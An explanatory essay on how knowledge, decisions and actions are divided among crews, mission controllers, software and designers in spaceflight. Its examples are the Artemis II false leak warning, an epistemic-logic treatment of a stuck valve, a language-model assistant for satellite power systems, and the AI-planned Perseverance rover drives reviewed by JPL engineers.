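# Who knows, decides and acts when people and capable machines run a spacecraft together

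## Joint human–machine systems in spaceflight

A spacecraft seldom has a single operator. On a crewed flight, the astronauts, a control team on Earth and software at both ends share the work, often within the same minute. On an uncrewed probe or rover, the control team and the software share it. Analysts can treat these people and machines as one unit, called a joint human–machine system, because the work depends on what they do together. Attribution means identifying which parties in that system a piece of knowledge, a decision or an action belongs to, wholly or in part. The designers are also a party, because the software carries out choices they made months or years earlier.

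On 2 April 2026 the four astronauts of Artemis II, the first crew to fly around the Moon since Apollo, were about to leave Earth orbit in their Orion capsule when the onboard computer warned of a suspected cabin leak. The pilot, Victor Glover, recalled that the message came 15 minutes before the engine burn that would put them on course, and that it could have changed everything had it come five minutes later (Dobrijevic, 2026, *'Cabin leak suspected'*). His crewmate Jeremy Hansen recalled wondering whether they would have to call off the burn, get into their spacesuits and find a way home within a day (Folhapress, 2026, *Mensagem de alerta causou 'pequena surpresa' a astronautas da Artemis 2*). Houston then confirmed good cabin pressure, which the crew could also see on board, and the burn went ahead. The flight director, Judd Frieling, later called the warning a "false indication", according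 to JOE's *Artemis II crew received terrifying message*.

The cabin was sound, but the software first produced a message indicating otherwise. Crew and controllers both had good readings. Houston's figures come from the spacecraft by radio, however, so the two readings may have shared a sensor, and in that case Houston contributed expert judgement more than independent evidence. It is even harder to tell who decided to continue. Notebookcheck reported that "the decision was made to continue the lunar flight as planned", without naming who made it. NASA's agenda for the flight had astronaut Christina Koch setting up Orion's system for the burn and the main engine performing it. At least on paper, Koch helped send the ship to the Moon by preparing for the burn.

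### Why take the whole as the unit

Studying people and machines together comes from cognitive systems engineering, which Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded in the early 1980s. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), a reprint of their founding 1983 paper, defines a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. People clearly fit this definition. Hollnagel and Woods were more guarded about machines, but in a passage that the essay *Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2017) quotes, they held that a man-machine system "regarded as a whole is definitely a cognitive system".

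The field grew up after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when existing theories of safety could not explain how the operators had become confused about what was happening inside the reactor. Hollnagel and Woods pointed out that an operator works from a mental model of the machine, and that the machine is designed around a model of the operator, which the designer has to match to the real one. An investigator who inspects the person and the hardware separately will miss a mismatch between them, because the fault is in neither one alone.

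The argument that planning is something the whole system does establishes that studying the parts separately will not predict how they behave together. Read strictly, it may also seem to rule out identifying any one member's share of the planning, but it leaves open whether each part made a difference that someone could identify afterwards. For example, one can sensibly ask what the Artemis crew would have done if Houston had stayed silent.

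An older tradition answered this more simply, by looking up who had been assigned the job. Function allocation is the designer's assignment of each task to a person, a machine or both, and its classic source is a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Hollnagel (2018) summarised the reasoning that came to drive automation, which was that people are imprecise, variable and slow, so machines should take over their tasks. An allocation records what each party was supposed to do. Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, separates the task, which designers and managers prescribe, from the activity, which people actually perform. Attribution concerns the activity, and the written assignment is only a first guess at it. The guess is a poor one when two parties do the same thing, as when the crew and Houston both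 read the cabin pressure.

### The parties, and what each can see and command

"The ground" is many people with different expertise. According to NASA, each console in the front room of mission control covers one system or function, and larger teams of experts in "back rooms" support many of the consoles. NASA says more than 300 people supported Artemis II from the Orion Mission Evaluation Room alone. A team that size depends on transactive memory, its members' shared understanding of which of them knows what.

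Software also shapes what these people look at and helps them notice faults. In Smithsonian magazine's *It's Almost 'All Systems Go' for Artemis 2* (2026), a reporter who watched a training session in Houston describes a wall screen of "caution" and "warning" messages, which a computer generated when the live data differed from what controllers expected from the flight plan.

| Party | Information that reaches it | What it can command |
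|---|---|---|
| Crew (crewed missions only) | Cabin displays and alarms, the view outside, the sound and feel of the ship | Hand controllers and the settings of onboard systems |
| Ground team | Measurements and warnings that arrive by radio, and the crew's voices; from a rover, images and data that are already minutes old | The schedule and the advice to the crew; for a rover, instructions that it will carry out later |
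| Onboard software | Sensor readings with almost no delay | Alarms, and engines, valves or wheels within limits that people have set |
| Ground software | The same measurements after they arrive, and the values that planners expected | What appears on the controllers' screens |
| Designers | Tests and simulations, mostly before the flight | Thresholds, rules and default settings |

Near Earth, crew and controllers can work almost as if they were in one room. According to NASA, on the first day of Artemis II the crew reported a blinking fault light on the toilet, controllers assessed the data, and the two groups fixed the problem together. A rover mission has no crew on board to look at a fault as it happens. Everyone is on Earth, so the software has to handle anything that needs immediate attention.

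### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is the range of tasks that a machine can do well without help. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Artemis II flight plan called for Orion to separate from the rocket's upper stage and then perform an automated backflip to face the stage again. The software was capable of turning the ship, but people had decided in the plan whether and when it would do so.

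*Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy* (Jones, Stafford and colleagues), written for a partnership of American space agencies, defines autonomy as "some level of decision-making authority that resides within the system". The Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance are the standard example. They assess hazards and navigate on board while crossing rough ground (Wang 2025, *Space AI*), so they can choose how to get past a rock.

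Authority is a party's right to make a choice that binds the others. On 8 April the Artemis II crew were due to take manual control of Orion for a piloting demonstration, but mission managers cancelled it to make time for a test of the propulsion system, which had a small helium leak, according to Ars Technica's *Orion helium leak no threat to Artemis II reentry* (2026). The astronauts had already flown the ship by hand on the first day, but being able to fly it did not give them authority over the decision.

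Even specialists conflate these ideas. Jones and colleagues define autonomy as authority, then a page later as the "ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently", which is a definition of capability. Tokadlı and Dorneich, in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies*, expect an autonomous system to have more authority, responsibility and capability than an ordinary automated tool. The three may tend to increase together, but they don't have to, since an agency can forbid a very capable program to act or let a crude one act unsupervised.

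The word "system" can also mislead. Jones and colleagues include personnel in it and say that an autonomous system can have a crew. A capsule out of contact with Earth would therefore count as autonomous even if the astronauts made every choice themselves and the software did little. Several scales grade autonomy by level, and a grade is ambiguous until someone says whether "the system" includes the crew.

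### Signal delay

A spacecraft's distance from Earth affects where decisions should be made. Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, give the one-way signal time as 1.3 seconds for the Moon and 22 minutes for Mars at its farthest. A question and its answer therefore take 2.6 seconds and 44 minutes, respectively.

Suppose the leak warning appears with time T left before a burn, the one-way signal delay is d, and the controllers need time h to study the data. Their advice arrives in time only if 2d + h is less than T. If T is 15 minutes and the crew is near the Moon, the signal's round trip takes less than three seconds, so controllers in Houston would have nearly all of the 15 minutes to study the data. If the crew is at Mars when it is farthest from Earth, even an instant reply would arrive 29 minutes after the burn was due. At a one-way delay of seven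 and a half minutes, the round trip would take the full 15 minutes and leave the controllers no time to study the data.

Controllers can still prepare a crew for the situations they foresee, but off-nominal situations, which existing plans and procedures don't cover, are harder. Wu and Vera's report came out of a NASA meeting in August 2018 on faults that no established emergency drill covers but that develop too quickly to wait for help from Earth. Mission control now provides the diagnosis and decision support for such faults. On a distant flight, a crew of four would need that help on board and in real time, most likely from intelligent software. Wu and Vera warn against picturing this software as "MCC in a box", a mission control center packed into a computer. They think that it could do only part of what the ground does and that the crew would still solve problems with its help.

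Communication delay moves decisions from the ground to the spacecraft, but it does not determine whether the astronauts or the software make them, or whether one proposes and the other approves. Wu and Vera favoured a large role for the crew partly because they judged people far better than any foreseeable technology at adapting to new problems. They made that judgement in 2019. Better software would weaken it but would not shorten the 44-minute delay.

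### Who needs the attribution

Designers need to know what mission control contributes before they can move that contribution on board. Jones and colleagues recommend fuller documentation and sharing of anomalies in space operations, partly so that engineers can use the data to build systems that detect, diagnose and respond to faults. Recording only that "the team" solved a problem is of little use for this, because it leaves out which piece of work the new software would have to do.

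NASA's simulation supervisors put astronauts and flight controllers through simulated failures, as TIME's *Space Station 'Emergency' Turns Out to Be False Alarm* explains. If an exercise goes badly, trainers have to find out whether the crew misread a display, a controller gave poor advice or the software hid the relevant number. More practice will help with the first two problems but won't fix the software.

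The best precedent for certifiers comes from aviation. When airliners went from three people in the cockpit to two in the 1980s, the captain, the first officer and the onboard electronics took over the flight engineer's role. Boy and his colleagues developed methods for measuring workload and performance to help show that the smaller crew was as safe as the larger one. He concedes that at the time they overlooked a change in the pilot's job, from controlling the aircraft to managing the systems that controlled it. A tally of who performs which task can easily miss such a change.

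Accident investigators have to divide responsibility between people and machines after the fact, when it matters most. Boy describes how a collision-avoidance system began giving pilots orders to climb or descend that had previously come from air traffic controllers, which moved authority from people on the ground to a machine on the aircraft. He attributes the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen to people using this system wrongly. An investigator who instead blamed the design, or the rules for choosing between a machine's order and a controller's, would recommend different changes.

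### An older worry

These questions predate present-day AI. In *Issues on Combining Human and Non-Human Intelligence*, published by NASA in 1991, Statler and Connors of NASA's Ames Research Center discussed machine and human intelligence working "together as partners". They were writing about expert systems, which are programs that apply stored rules. Much of their evidence came from aircraft. The F-18 fighter's cockpit could show pilots 675 acronyms and 177 symbols, and they thought designers were close to the limit of what a person could take in.

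Statler and Connors argued that the proper allocation of functions was only part of the problem. The safest design might have people and machines duplicate or exchange functions in a "crew system" whose members share responsibility and authority. They also expected social problems. Junior crew members are often reluctant to question a senior one, even in critical situations, and people had shown the same reluctance to question automated systems that seemed reliable or authoritative. If a pilot defers in this way, the machine has partly made a decision that is formally the pilot's.

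They were concerned with performance and did not try to measure the person's or the machine's share. They did ask for new measures of how well a person and a machine cooperate on unexpected problems, because AI systems at the time were usually judged by whether they had reached operational use. Some of the problems they listed as unsolved are now dated. For example, they did not know how to make an expert system learn from experience, but learning from data is now ordinary. Their example of a racing car that automatically compensated for a failed brake is still relevant. The equipment made up for the loss of three brakes, one after another, so smoothly that the driver noticed nothing until the fourth failed.

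## Knowledge: what the crew, the ground team and the software each know

The racing driver in Statler and Connors's example did not know that three brakes had failed, although the equipment that compensated for them must have registered each failure. Whether the car "knew" depends on what "know" means, and people use the word for at least four different things on a spacecraft.

On Artemis II, a cabin pressure value in the computer's memory is stored data, whether or not anyone looks at it. It is also retrievable information for an astronaut who can display it in time to use it. If she reads the value and concludes that the cabin is sound, she holds a belief with grounds, because she could give Houston her reason. A group can also have knowledge that none of its members has. For example, an astronaut might hear a pump rattle, while a controller remembers from ground tests that this pump rattles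 only when a bearing is worn. Neither knows that the bearing is worn until they talk.

An investigator can easily mistake evidence of what the software recorded for evidence of what people knew. A log with a bad reading at 14:05 proves only that the computer stored it. To write that "the crew knew", the investigator also has to show that a crew member found the reading among all the others and understood it.

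### How a cockpit remembers

Distributed cognition is the idea that remembering, calculating and other mental work can take place across several people and their tools, as well as inside one head. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* takes the cockpit of a mid-sized airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, as its unit of study. As an airliner slows to land, its crew has to extend the slats and flaps, movable parts that enlarge the wing, to maintain enough lift. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. The crew has to make each change close to the right speed, because extending the parts too early puts a heavy load on them and extending them too late risks a stall.

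The pilots don't have to memorise these speeds. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display and finds the card for that weight in a printed booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum of 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 knots with only the slats out, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at their largest setting. The pilot posts the card where both can see it, and each pilot slides small markers, called "speed bugs", around the rim of their own airspeed dial to match. They can then watch the needle approach a marker. Before landing, each pilot checks their markers against the other pilot's and the card.

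Hutchins described the booklet as a long-term memory that belongs to the cockpit. Each card lists the speeds for a given weight, so a pilot who opens the booklet at the right card doesn't have to calculate them. He also pointed out that an observer can watch these steps but has to infer the processes inside a pilot's head from behaviour. If the markers are in the wrong place, an investigator trying to attribute the error can therefore ask whether the weight display was wrong, a pilot chose the wrong card or someone set the markers badly. Hutchins had observed more than 100 flights, but his account is stylised and follows an airline's manual. It explains how the procedure works but doesn't measure how much pilots rely on their own memories.

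Mission control has something similar, a wall screen that flags any difference between the live data and the flight plan. The planners worked out the expected values beforehand, so the controllers have less to remember.

A system can process information without knowing anything, so we need not conclude that a cockpit knows its speeds. If a pilot posts the wrong speed card for the aircraft's weight, the mistake belongs to the pilots. The philosopher Ronald Giere accepted distributed cognition in science without accepting distributed knowing. Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, objected that Giere's version still had all the marks of individual cognition. Giere replied in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* that scientific cognition centres on people even though it extends beyond them.

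Giere's separation suits the cockpit well. A pilot who glances at a marker knows the speed, with help from a card and a colleague, and there is no need to attribute any further knowledge to the cockpit itself. The rattling pump is a harder case, because no individual knows about the bearing before the astronaut and the controller talk, though nobody can act on it yet either. It seems better to treat the bearing problem as something they could work out by pooling what each has noticed, an idea that can be defined exactly in logic.

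### Who knows that the valve is open?

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, applied it to a human operator, an automatic system and their surroundings. An agent's local state is all the information available to it at a given instant. If its local state would be the same in two situations, it can't distinguish them. The agent knows a fact if that fact is true in every situation that it can't distinguish from the actual one. In symbols:

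Kᵢφ holds at (r, m) if and only if φ holds at every (r′, m′) such that (r, m) ∼ᵢ (r′, m′)

Here Kᵢφ means "agent i knows φ", r is a possible history of the system, m is a moment in it, and ∼ᵢ means "indistinguishable to i". One of their examples is a car's warning light for low brake fluid. If the light might be broken, a driver who sees it off can't tell whether the reservoir is full, or nearly empty and the light is dead, so she doesn't know that she has enough fluid, even if she does.

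Suppose an astronaut commands a coolant valve to close, but it sticks open. A sensor reports the valve's position to the software. The astronaut's panel shows only that the command was sent, though she could open a hatch and look at the valve.

| Situation | Valve | Sensor reading (software only) | What the astronaut has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed | "Closed" | The panel |
| B (actual) | Open | "Open" | The panel |
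| C | Open | "Open" | The panel and the valve |
| D | Closed | "Open", because the sensor has failed | The panel |

In B, the astronaut sees the same panel she would see in A or D. The valve is closed in both, so she doesn't know that it is open. The software's reading rules out A but leaves B, C and D. Since the valve is closed in D, the software doesn't know that it is open either, even though its reading is correct.

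An engineer on the ground has test records showing that this sensor never reads "open" on a closed valve. She can rule out D, but she hasn't seen the reading, so A is still possible for her and she doesn't know the valve's position. If someone combined her records with the software's reading, only B and C would remain, and the valve is open in both. Logicians say a group has distributed knowledge of whatever is true in every situation that its members' pooled information leaves possible. This makes precise the idea of "knowledge that only the group has". But the knowledge has no practical use until the reading reaches the engineer or her records reach the spacecraft.

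Suppose the engineer sends her finding up and the software can now use it. The software then knows that the valve is open, or K(software, open) for short. It still doesn't know whether the astronaut knows, because it can't distinguish B from C, and in C she has looked. A switch on the hatch would help. If it shows that nobody has opened the hatch, then only B remains, and in B the astronaut doesn't know. So:

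K(software, not K(astronaut, open))

In words, the software knows that the crew does not know. Moses and Shamo mention that their notation allows statements about one agent's knowledge of another's, but they don't develop the idea. Such a statement could help a designer identify when an alarm would give the crew new information and when it would only repeat what they had already seen.

The result depends on listing the right situations. If Houston might have told the astronaut about the valve over a radio channel that the software doesn't monitor, there is a fifth situation, and the software no longer knows that she doesn't know. An open hatch wouldn't prove that she knows either, since she might have looked inside without noticing the valve. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, explain that engineers can model machines because they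 design them, while a model of a person has to account for psychology and behaviour that are hard to formalise. Software that tracks what the crew knows needs a model of a person.

### What the definition gets right and wrong

Under this definition, an agent can know only what is true. Orion's software did not know that the cabin was leaking, because it wasn't, and "suspected" was the right word for the warning. The definition also explains why Houston's reading would have added little if it came from the same sensor as the crew's. Combining the two readings could not have ruled out a failure of that sensor.

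Moses and Shamo treat a machine's knowledge as something that people ascribe to it from outside. K(software, open) means that the data available to the software rule out a closed valve. It doesn't mean that the software has a belief or could defend one.

The definition credits people with too much knowledge. It implies that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, so a chess player would know the result of a game after the first move. Moses and Shamo therefore define a more limited "bounded knowledge" for the human operator. It starts with what the displays show and adds what a trained person concludes at a glance, such as which of two numbers is larger. The operator then applies a fixed list of learned inferences once, without drawing further inferences from the results. For example, a pilot on final approach sees that the flaps are not fully extended and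 the wheels are up. She recognises immediately that the aircraft isn't ready to land, and infers from her training that she must climb away and try again.

Bounded knowledge can be false, since a display can be wrong or a learned rule mistaken. Moses and Shamo call an operator's knowledge sound if it is all true, and adequate if she can also always recognise an unacceptable state of the system. They imagine a designer who saves money by fitting a single "wheels up" indicator. When it turns off, the pilot can't tell whether the wheels are locked down or still moving. Her knowledge of the wheels may be sound, but it isn't adequate for landing. If she touches down too early, it is correct to say that she did not know the wheels were still moving, but the designer's choice of indicator left her unable to know.

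### Knowing whom to ask

The engineer's test records could help only if someone thought to ask her. In a team with good transactive memory, someone quickly thinks to do so. The flight controller doesn't need to know how the sensor fails, as long as he knows who does and can reach her in time. Members also use their understanding of one another's expertise to decide who should receive new information and be responsible for it.

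Verhoeven, Kramer and Shuffler (2022), in *Multiteam Systems in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, interviewed ten current and former NASA staff about how the many teams in spaceflight work together. The interviewees included former astronauts, members of mission control and people who had taken part in simulated missions on Earth. The researchers asked a loose set of questions by conference call and, to protect anonymity, relied on assistants' notes instead of recordings. Two of them then counted how many interviewees had raised each theme. All ten talked about shared identity, nine about leadership and eight about a common understanding of goals and the state of the mission. Only two raised transactive memory, the shared understanding of who knows what.

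The fact that only two of the ten interviewees mentioned this problem doesn't show that it is minor. They could move between topics as they liked, so the count reflects what came up in conversation, and ten volunteers can't establish how often anything happens in spaceflight. One interviewee gave a more informative description, saying that two teams often believe their responsibilities overlap when there is really a gap between them, because each is trying to respect the other. This person said the danger comes "if we both turn away because we think it's the other person's job".

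Here each team is wrong about the other, and neither gets any sign of it. It is as if the astronaut relied on the software to watch the valve while the software's designers relied on the astronaut to look behind the hatch. An investigator who later asked who had been watching would get two sincere but contradictory answers. The investigator should conclude that nobody knew about the valve and that each side wrongly believed the other did.

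People's understanding of the team also varied with their role in it. Flight directors recognised how many teams a mission needs, while behavioural health specialists concentrated on the teams that keep the crew well. Even people who understand the team accurately may not learn what others on it know. One interviewee mentioned astronauts who hide an injury because they don't want to lose their place on a mission, so the doctors don't find out even though they know whom to ask.

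Verhoeven and colleagues recommend cross-training and regular updates among all the teams. One of their interviewees wanted crews to understand the spacecraft's systems better, so they could deal with problems without relying completely on the ground. But a small crew can't learn everything the specialists in the back rooms know, so software would probably have to hold much of the rest.

### When one member is an AI system

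A team can fairly easily fit a human expert into its transactive memory. A controller who has worked on life support for ten years will still know about life support tomorrow, and her colleagues learn where her expertise ends, partly because she tells them. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) lists how people and AI agents represent one another's knowledge and skills as one of the basic problems for mixed teams. Both the people and the AI agents face this problem, as in the valve example.

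Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, argue that AI is so opaque that it is practically impossible to "know what the AI knows". They studied 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses, in 45 teams of four, who treated a simulated patient using a ventilator that adapts to the patient's breathing. An observer coded each team's actions, and the researchers tested which actions tended to follow which. In the better-performing half of the teams, consulting the ventilator was followed by a new idea about the diagnosis more often than chance would predict (z = 3.01, with values above 1.96 counted as significant). In the other half, the link was weaker and not significant (z = 1.55). In both groups, asking a human colleague was followed by a new idea less often than chance would predict.

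The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they consulted the ventilator. The difference seems to lie in how they used the information, though the study was observational and good clinicians may be better at using any source. The ventilator is also an easy case because it has one function and every participant had worked with it for at least six months, long enough to learn what it is good for.

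A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, has no such clear boundary. Whether it answers correctly can depend on how someone words the question, which documents it has been given and which version is running. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, warn that language models can invent information or present outdated information with confidence. They want these systems to show where the information they retrieve came from, and they want people to check it. They also see a role for AI in keeping track of which team member knows what, so a language model might end up maintaining the team's transactive memory even though it is the hardest system to place in it.

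In Moses and Shamo's framework, describing bounded knowledge requires the knower's local state and a list of the inferences the knower can make. Engineers can record much of a language model's local state, including its version, the question and the documents it received, which they can't do for a person. But nobody can list all the inferences the model can make. Colleagues can find out which documents the model has and how it did in tests, but those tests are a much less reliable guide to an unfamiliar problem than a known expert's reputation, because a small change in the question may take the model outside what anyone tested.

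### An assistant for spacecraft power systems

*Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes SpaceHMchat, a language-model assistant built for the ground teams that look after satellites' power systems. It helps them recognise a system's state, detect anomalies, identify the fault and choose a repair. The developers tested it with a replica power system in which they could deliberately create faults.

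To suggest a repair, the program searches design documents, manuals, past fault reports and archived consultations with experts, and can also search the web. It then writes an answer from the passages it finds. Finding likely causes, assessing the risk and suggesting a repair each took about 2 minutes and 7 seconds on average. The developers say human experts take more than 30 minutes, but report no measurement. Doing the three tasks one after another would take the program about 6 minutes and 20 seconds. If a fault appeared 15 minutes before an engine burn, as on Artemis II, people would have more than eight minutes left to check the answer, whereas a half-hour search would finish too late.

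The lost citations matter when an operator checks a statement. In 50 test runs the program gave 965 references, 939 of which led to a document that someone could open. The other 26, or 2.7%, lost their source while the model was writing. Di and colleagues say that the content of these 26 was in the document store and that the model invented nothing. But on the operator's screen, a true statement with a missing source looks the same as an invented one, so by the logical definition she doesn't know the statement is true until she finds the document herself.

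The tests also show that two answers from the same assistant can have very different origins. It recognised the state of the power system correctly in all 50 runs by following a decision tree that people had written into its instructions. Without the tree, the underlying model failed at this task. The tree's first step, for instance, checks whether the solar panel's voltage is above 1 volt, which means that the spacecraft is in sunlight. The tree works much like the card in Hutchins's cockpit. Most of the knowledge in such an answer comes from experts, who did the difficult part in advance, and the program only has to find the branch that applies.

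To identify faults, by contrast, the developers trained a model on past examples, and it was right in 89.43% of more than 85,000 samples. Experts supplied the examples, but nobody wrote rules that an investigator could use to trace a particular answer. The program gives a reason with each diagnosis, but Gonzalez and colleagues caution that explanations a model generates after the fact can be incomplete or misleading. The stated reason may therefore not be what produced the diagnosis.

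All these results come from the developers' own tests on the ground, where the assistant can search the web and people can keep adding to its documents. On a ship near Mars, the signal delay would make a web search too slow for an urgent fault. A copy on board would rely mainly on the documents it carried, while a copy in mission control could keep receiving new test records. The two could give different answers about the same valve. An investigator would need to find out which copy the crew had asked and when someone had last updated it to establish what information the assistant had.

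## Decision: who chose the route of a Mars rover

An astronaut who asks an onboard assistant about a valve still has to decide what to do with the answer. Such a decision has at least five steps: setting the goal, generating options, judging them, choosing one and, if the choice needs authority, approving it. One person can do all of this in a few seconds, so the steps are easy to miss. On a spacecraft, different parties often carry out different steps, so "who decided?" can have a different answer for each step.

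The team that runs the Mars rover Perseverance already divides its work this way without an AI model. In July 2025 its scientists wanted to grind a patch on a small rock, Drakes Point, so that instruments could examine it. According to *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, the engineers thought the rock would probably turn under the drill. They debated whether this could damage the rover, concluded that it could only interrupt the work, and went ahead. The rock moved and the drilling stopped, but the drill had already made a usable patch. At another rock, Great Mountain, the surface was rougher than the engineers' guidelines allowed. The team accepted the risk because the scientists badly wanted that rock, and the drill slipped before it could make a patch. An investigator who asked only who had sent the command would miss the scientists' part in both attempts.

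People can also shape a decision without thinking of themselves as making it. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who worked on Perseverance or its predecessor, Curiosity. Some of them had the job of narrowing down the options before the scientists and engineers chose. One interviewee described the person in this role as a facilitator, not the decision maker. But the scientists and engineers could choose only from the options this person left them.

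Choosing, approving and failing to object are easy to confuse because all three can end with the same plan going ahead. A party chooses when it selects among options available to it. It approves when it authorises a plan that someone else selected and that can't proceed without its consent. It fails to object when a plan will proceed by default and it doesn't intervene. To tell approval from a failure to object, one can ask what would have happened if the party had done nothing. A rover stays parked if its engineers send no commands, so engineers who send the commands for a drive have approved it. If software sent every plan automatically unless an engineer pressed "stop", the log would look the same whether she was satisfied with the plan or had never looked at it.

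### From orbital images to wheel tracks

The Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and another 246 metres two days later. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had generated the waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, normally study the terrain and place the waypoints themselves, usually no more than 100 metres apart. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence.

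Neither JPL nor Anthropic says who picked the destinations, but Chan and colleagues describe the usual process. Scientists set milestones two or three months ahead, then plan the next three to five Martian days, and then agree with the engineers on exactly what the rover will do the next day. JPL also used the December drives to test whether a model could take over some of the planners' work.

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers gave the model data and experience they had collected over years of driving the rover. Some of the judgement in the route therefore came from people who had learned which ground to avoid, as a pilot's landing speed comes from whoever calculated the card. Neither organisation describes this material in detail, so we cannot say how much of the judgement came from them.

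Claude then analysed orbital images of Mars and data on the slope of the ground to find features such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. At this stage Claude was generating, judging and choosing the route. Anthropic describes repeated revisions of one path, so the engineers seem to have received a single recommendation. The human facilitators in Chan's study at least offered their colleagues several options.

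The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, which covered more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and changed it at a narrow corridor, where pictures from the rover's cameras, which Claude hadn't seen, gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, an annotated image of the 10 December drive, also marks a short stretch at the start that the rover's drivers chose using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead.

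The rover's self-driving software still picks the path between the waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the options that the software evaluated moment by moment on 10 December. The drivers use this animation afterwards to understand why the rover took one path over another. Because of the signal delay, they could not have objected during the drive. But people can set limits in advance by allowing the software to pick routes only inside "keep-in zones", which NASA outlines on its map.

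Figures from Maimone and colleagues give a rough minimum for how far the rover drove on 10 December with its software free to choose the route. Up to 11 December 2025, the rover had never covered more than about 93 metres in one Martian day by simply following a path from Earth, or more than 39 metres in a mode that stops at obstacles without going around them. Those two modes can account for at most 132 of the 246 metres driven on 10 December. For most of the remaining 114 metres or more, the rover must have been in the mode that lets it find its own way around hazards.

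### Two accounts of who planned it

JPL said that the team used AI to create the route "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic, which made the AI, described people as having a larger role.

| Part of the work | JPL's announcement | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Material for the model | The same images and data that human planners rely on | Overhead images and years of driving experience, but no ground-level images |
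| Placing the waypoints | The AI | Claude, which then revised its own draft |
| Purpose of the simulation | To make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's software | To check the rover's predicted positions and look for hazards |
| Changes by people | None mentioned | Minor changes, including one in a narrow corridor |

The two accounts mostly agree if "planned" means placing the first set of waypoints. JPL can then say that no human planner placed them, and Anthropic can say that people supplied context beforehand and made changes afterwards. If "planned" means settling the whole route that went to Mars, JPL's phrase is wrong, as NASA's own map shows. JPL (2025) had made a more modest claim earlier, writing on the day of the second drive that generative AI "can assist rover planners" in creating routes.

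Anthropic's and JPL's accounts of the images are harder to reconcile. Anthropic says that human planners combine images from orbit with images from the rover's cameras, and that Claude hadn't seen the ground-level ones. JPL's phrase "same imagery" is accurate only if it meant the images from orbit. This matters because the one change that Anthropic describes in detail was based on the ground-level images.

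The simulation is also a weaker check as JPL describes it than as Anthropic does. A compatibility test shows that the rover can carry out the commands, even if the route is bad. A search for hazards tests the route, but only against the terrain that people have put into the simulation. Maimone and colleagues recount an earlier climb, up a slope called Summerland Trail, that the team expected to be simple because it looked like ground rovers had crossed before. The slope turned out to be loose, and many drives stopped early. A simulation with half a million variables could be wrong in the same way if it were based on the same assumptions about the ground.

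Anthropic had a commercial reason to give Claude the credit, so its statement that people changed the route is fairly credible. Its description of the changes as minor deserves more caution. A small correction can matter a lot in a corridor with sand on both sides, and Anthropic notes that the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

Some press reports credited the AI with more than JPL did. Kuthunur (2026), in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, described a drive "fully planned by artificial intelligence" and a demonstration that needed no manual input. That can't be right for the 10 December drive, because the drivers determined its opening stretch. R&D World, by contrast, reported both the simulation and the engineers' changes.

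JPL doesn't seem to have published a technical paper that could settle what people changed. A paper on the rover's operations by Maimone, Verma and their colleagues at JPL covers both dates but doesn't mention that AI planned the drives, although Verma had spoken publicly about the demonstration. In November, *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) still cited only JPL's press announcement for the drives. A fuller account may yet come, since in August *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) described the route-planning tool as something NASA was still testing. For now, outsiders can't compare Claude's first waypoints with the ones the engineers sent.

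### When nobody has finished stating the goal

Chan and colleagues found that Mars scientists often can't tell the machine what they want in advance. The scientists start with rough estimates of what the rover could observe and what resources it will have. As data arrive, they gradually work out what they want by comparing possible plans and negotiating with colleagues. Chan and colleagues contrast this with a common assumption in work on automated planning, that people can state their intent perfectly before planning begins.

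Nine of the ten interviewees worked at JPL, and the study predates the use of language models for planning rover drives. We can't tell from it how often an incomplete goal causes trouble. But the difficulty it describes will affect any planner, human or machine, that has to work from instructions written beforehand, although a human planner can walk over and ask the people who wrote them.

Suppose scientists tell a program to reach a ridge and look at interesting rocks on the way. Route A takes two hours and passes no outcrops. Route B takes three hours and passes two. The program might score each route by counting outcrops and subtracting a penalty w for every hour:

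score = outcrops − w × hours

A scores −2w and B scores 2 − 3w, so B scores higher whenever w is less than 2. The scientists never said how many outcrops an hour is worth, but the program can't rank the routes without a value for w. It might use a default that a designer chose, or infer a value from past drives. A language model might use whatever its training has led it to treat as sensible. Any of these values would settle a part of the goal that the scientists left open.

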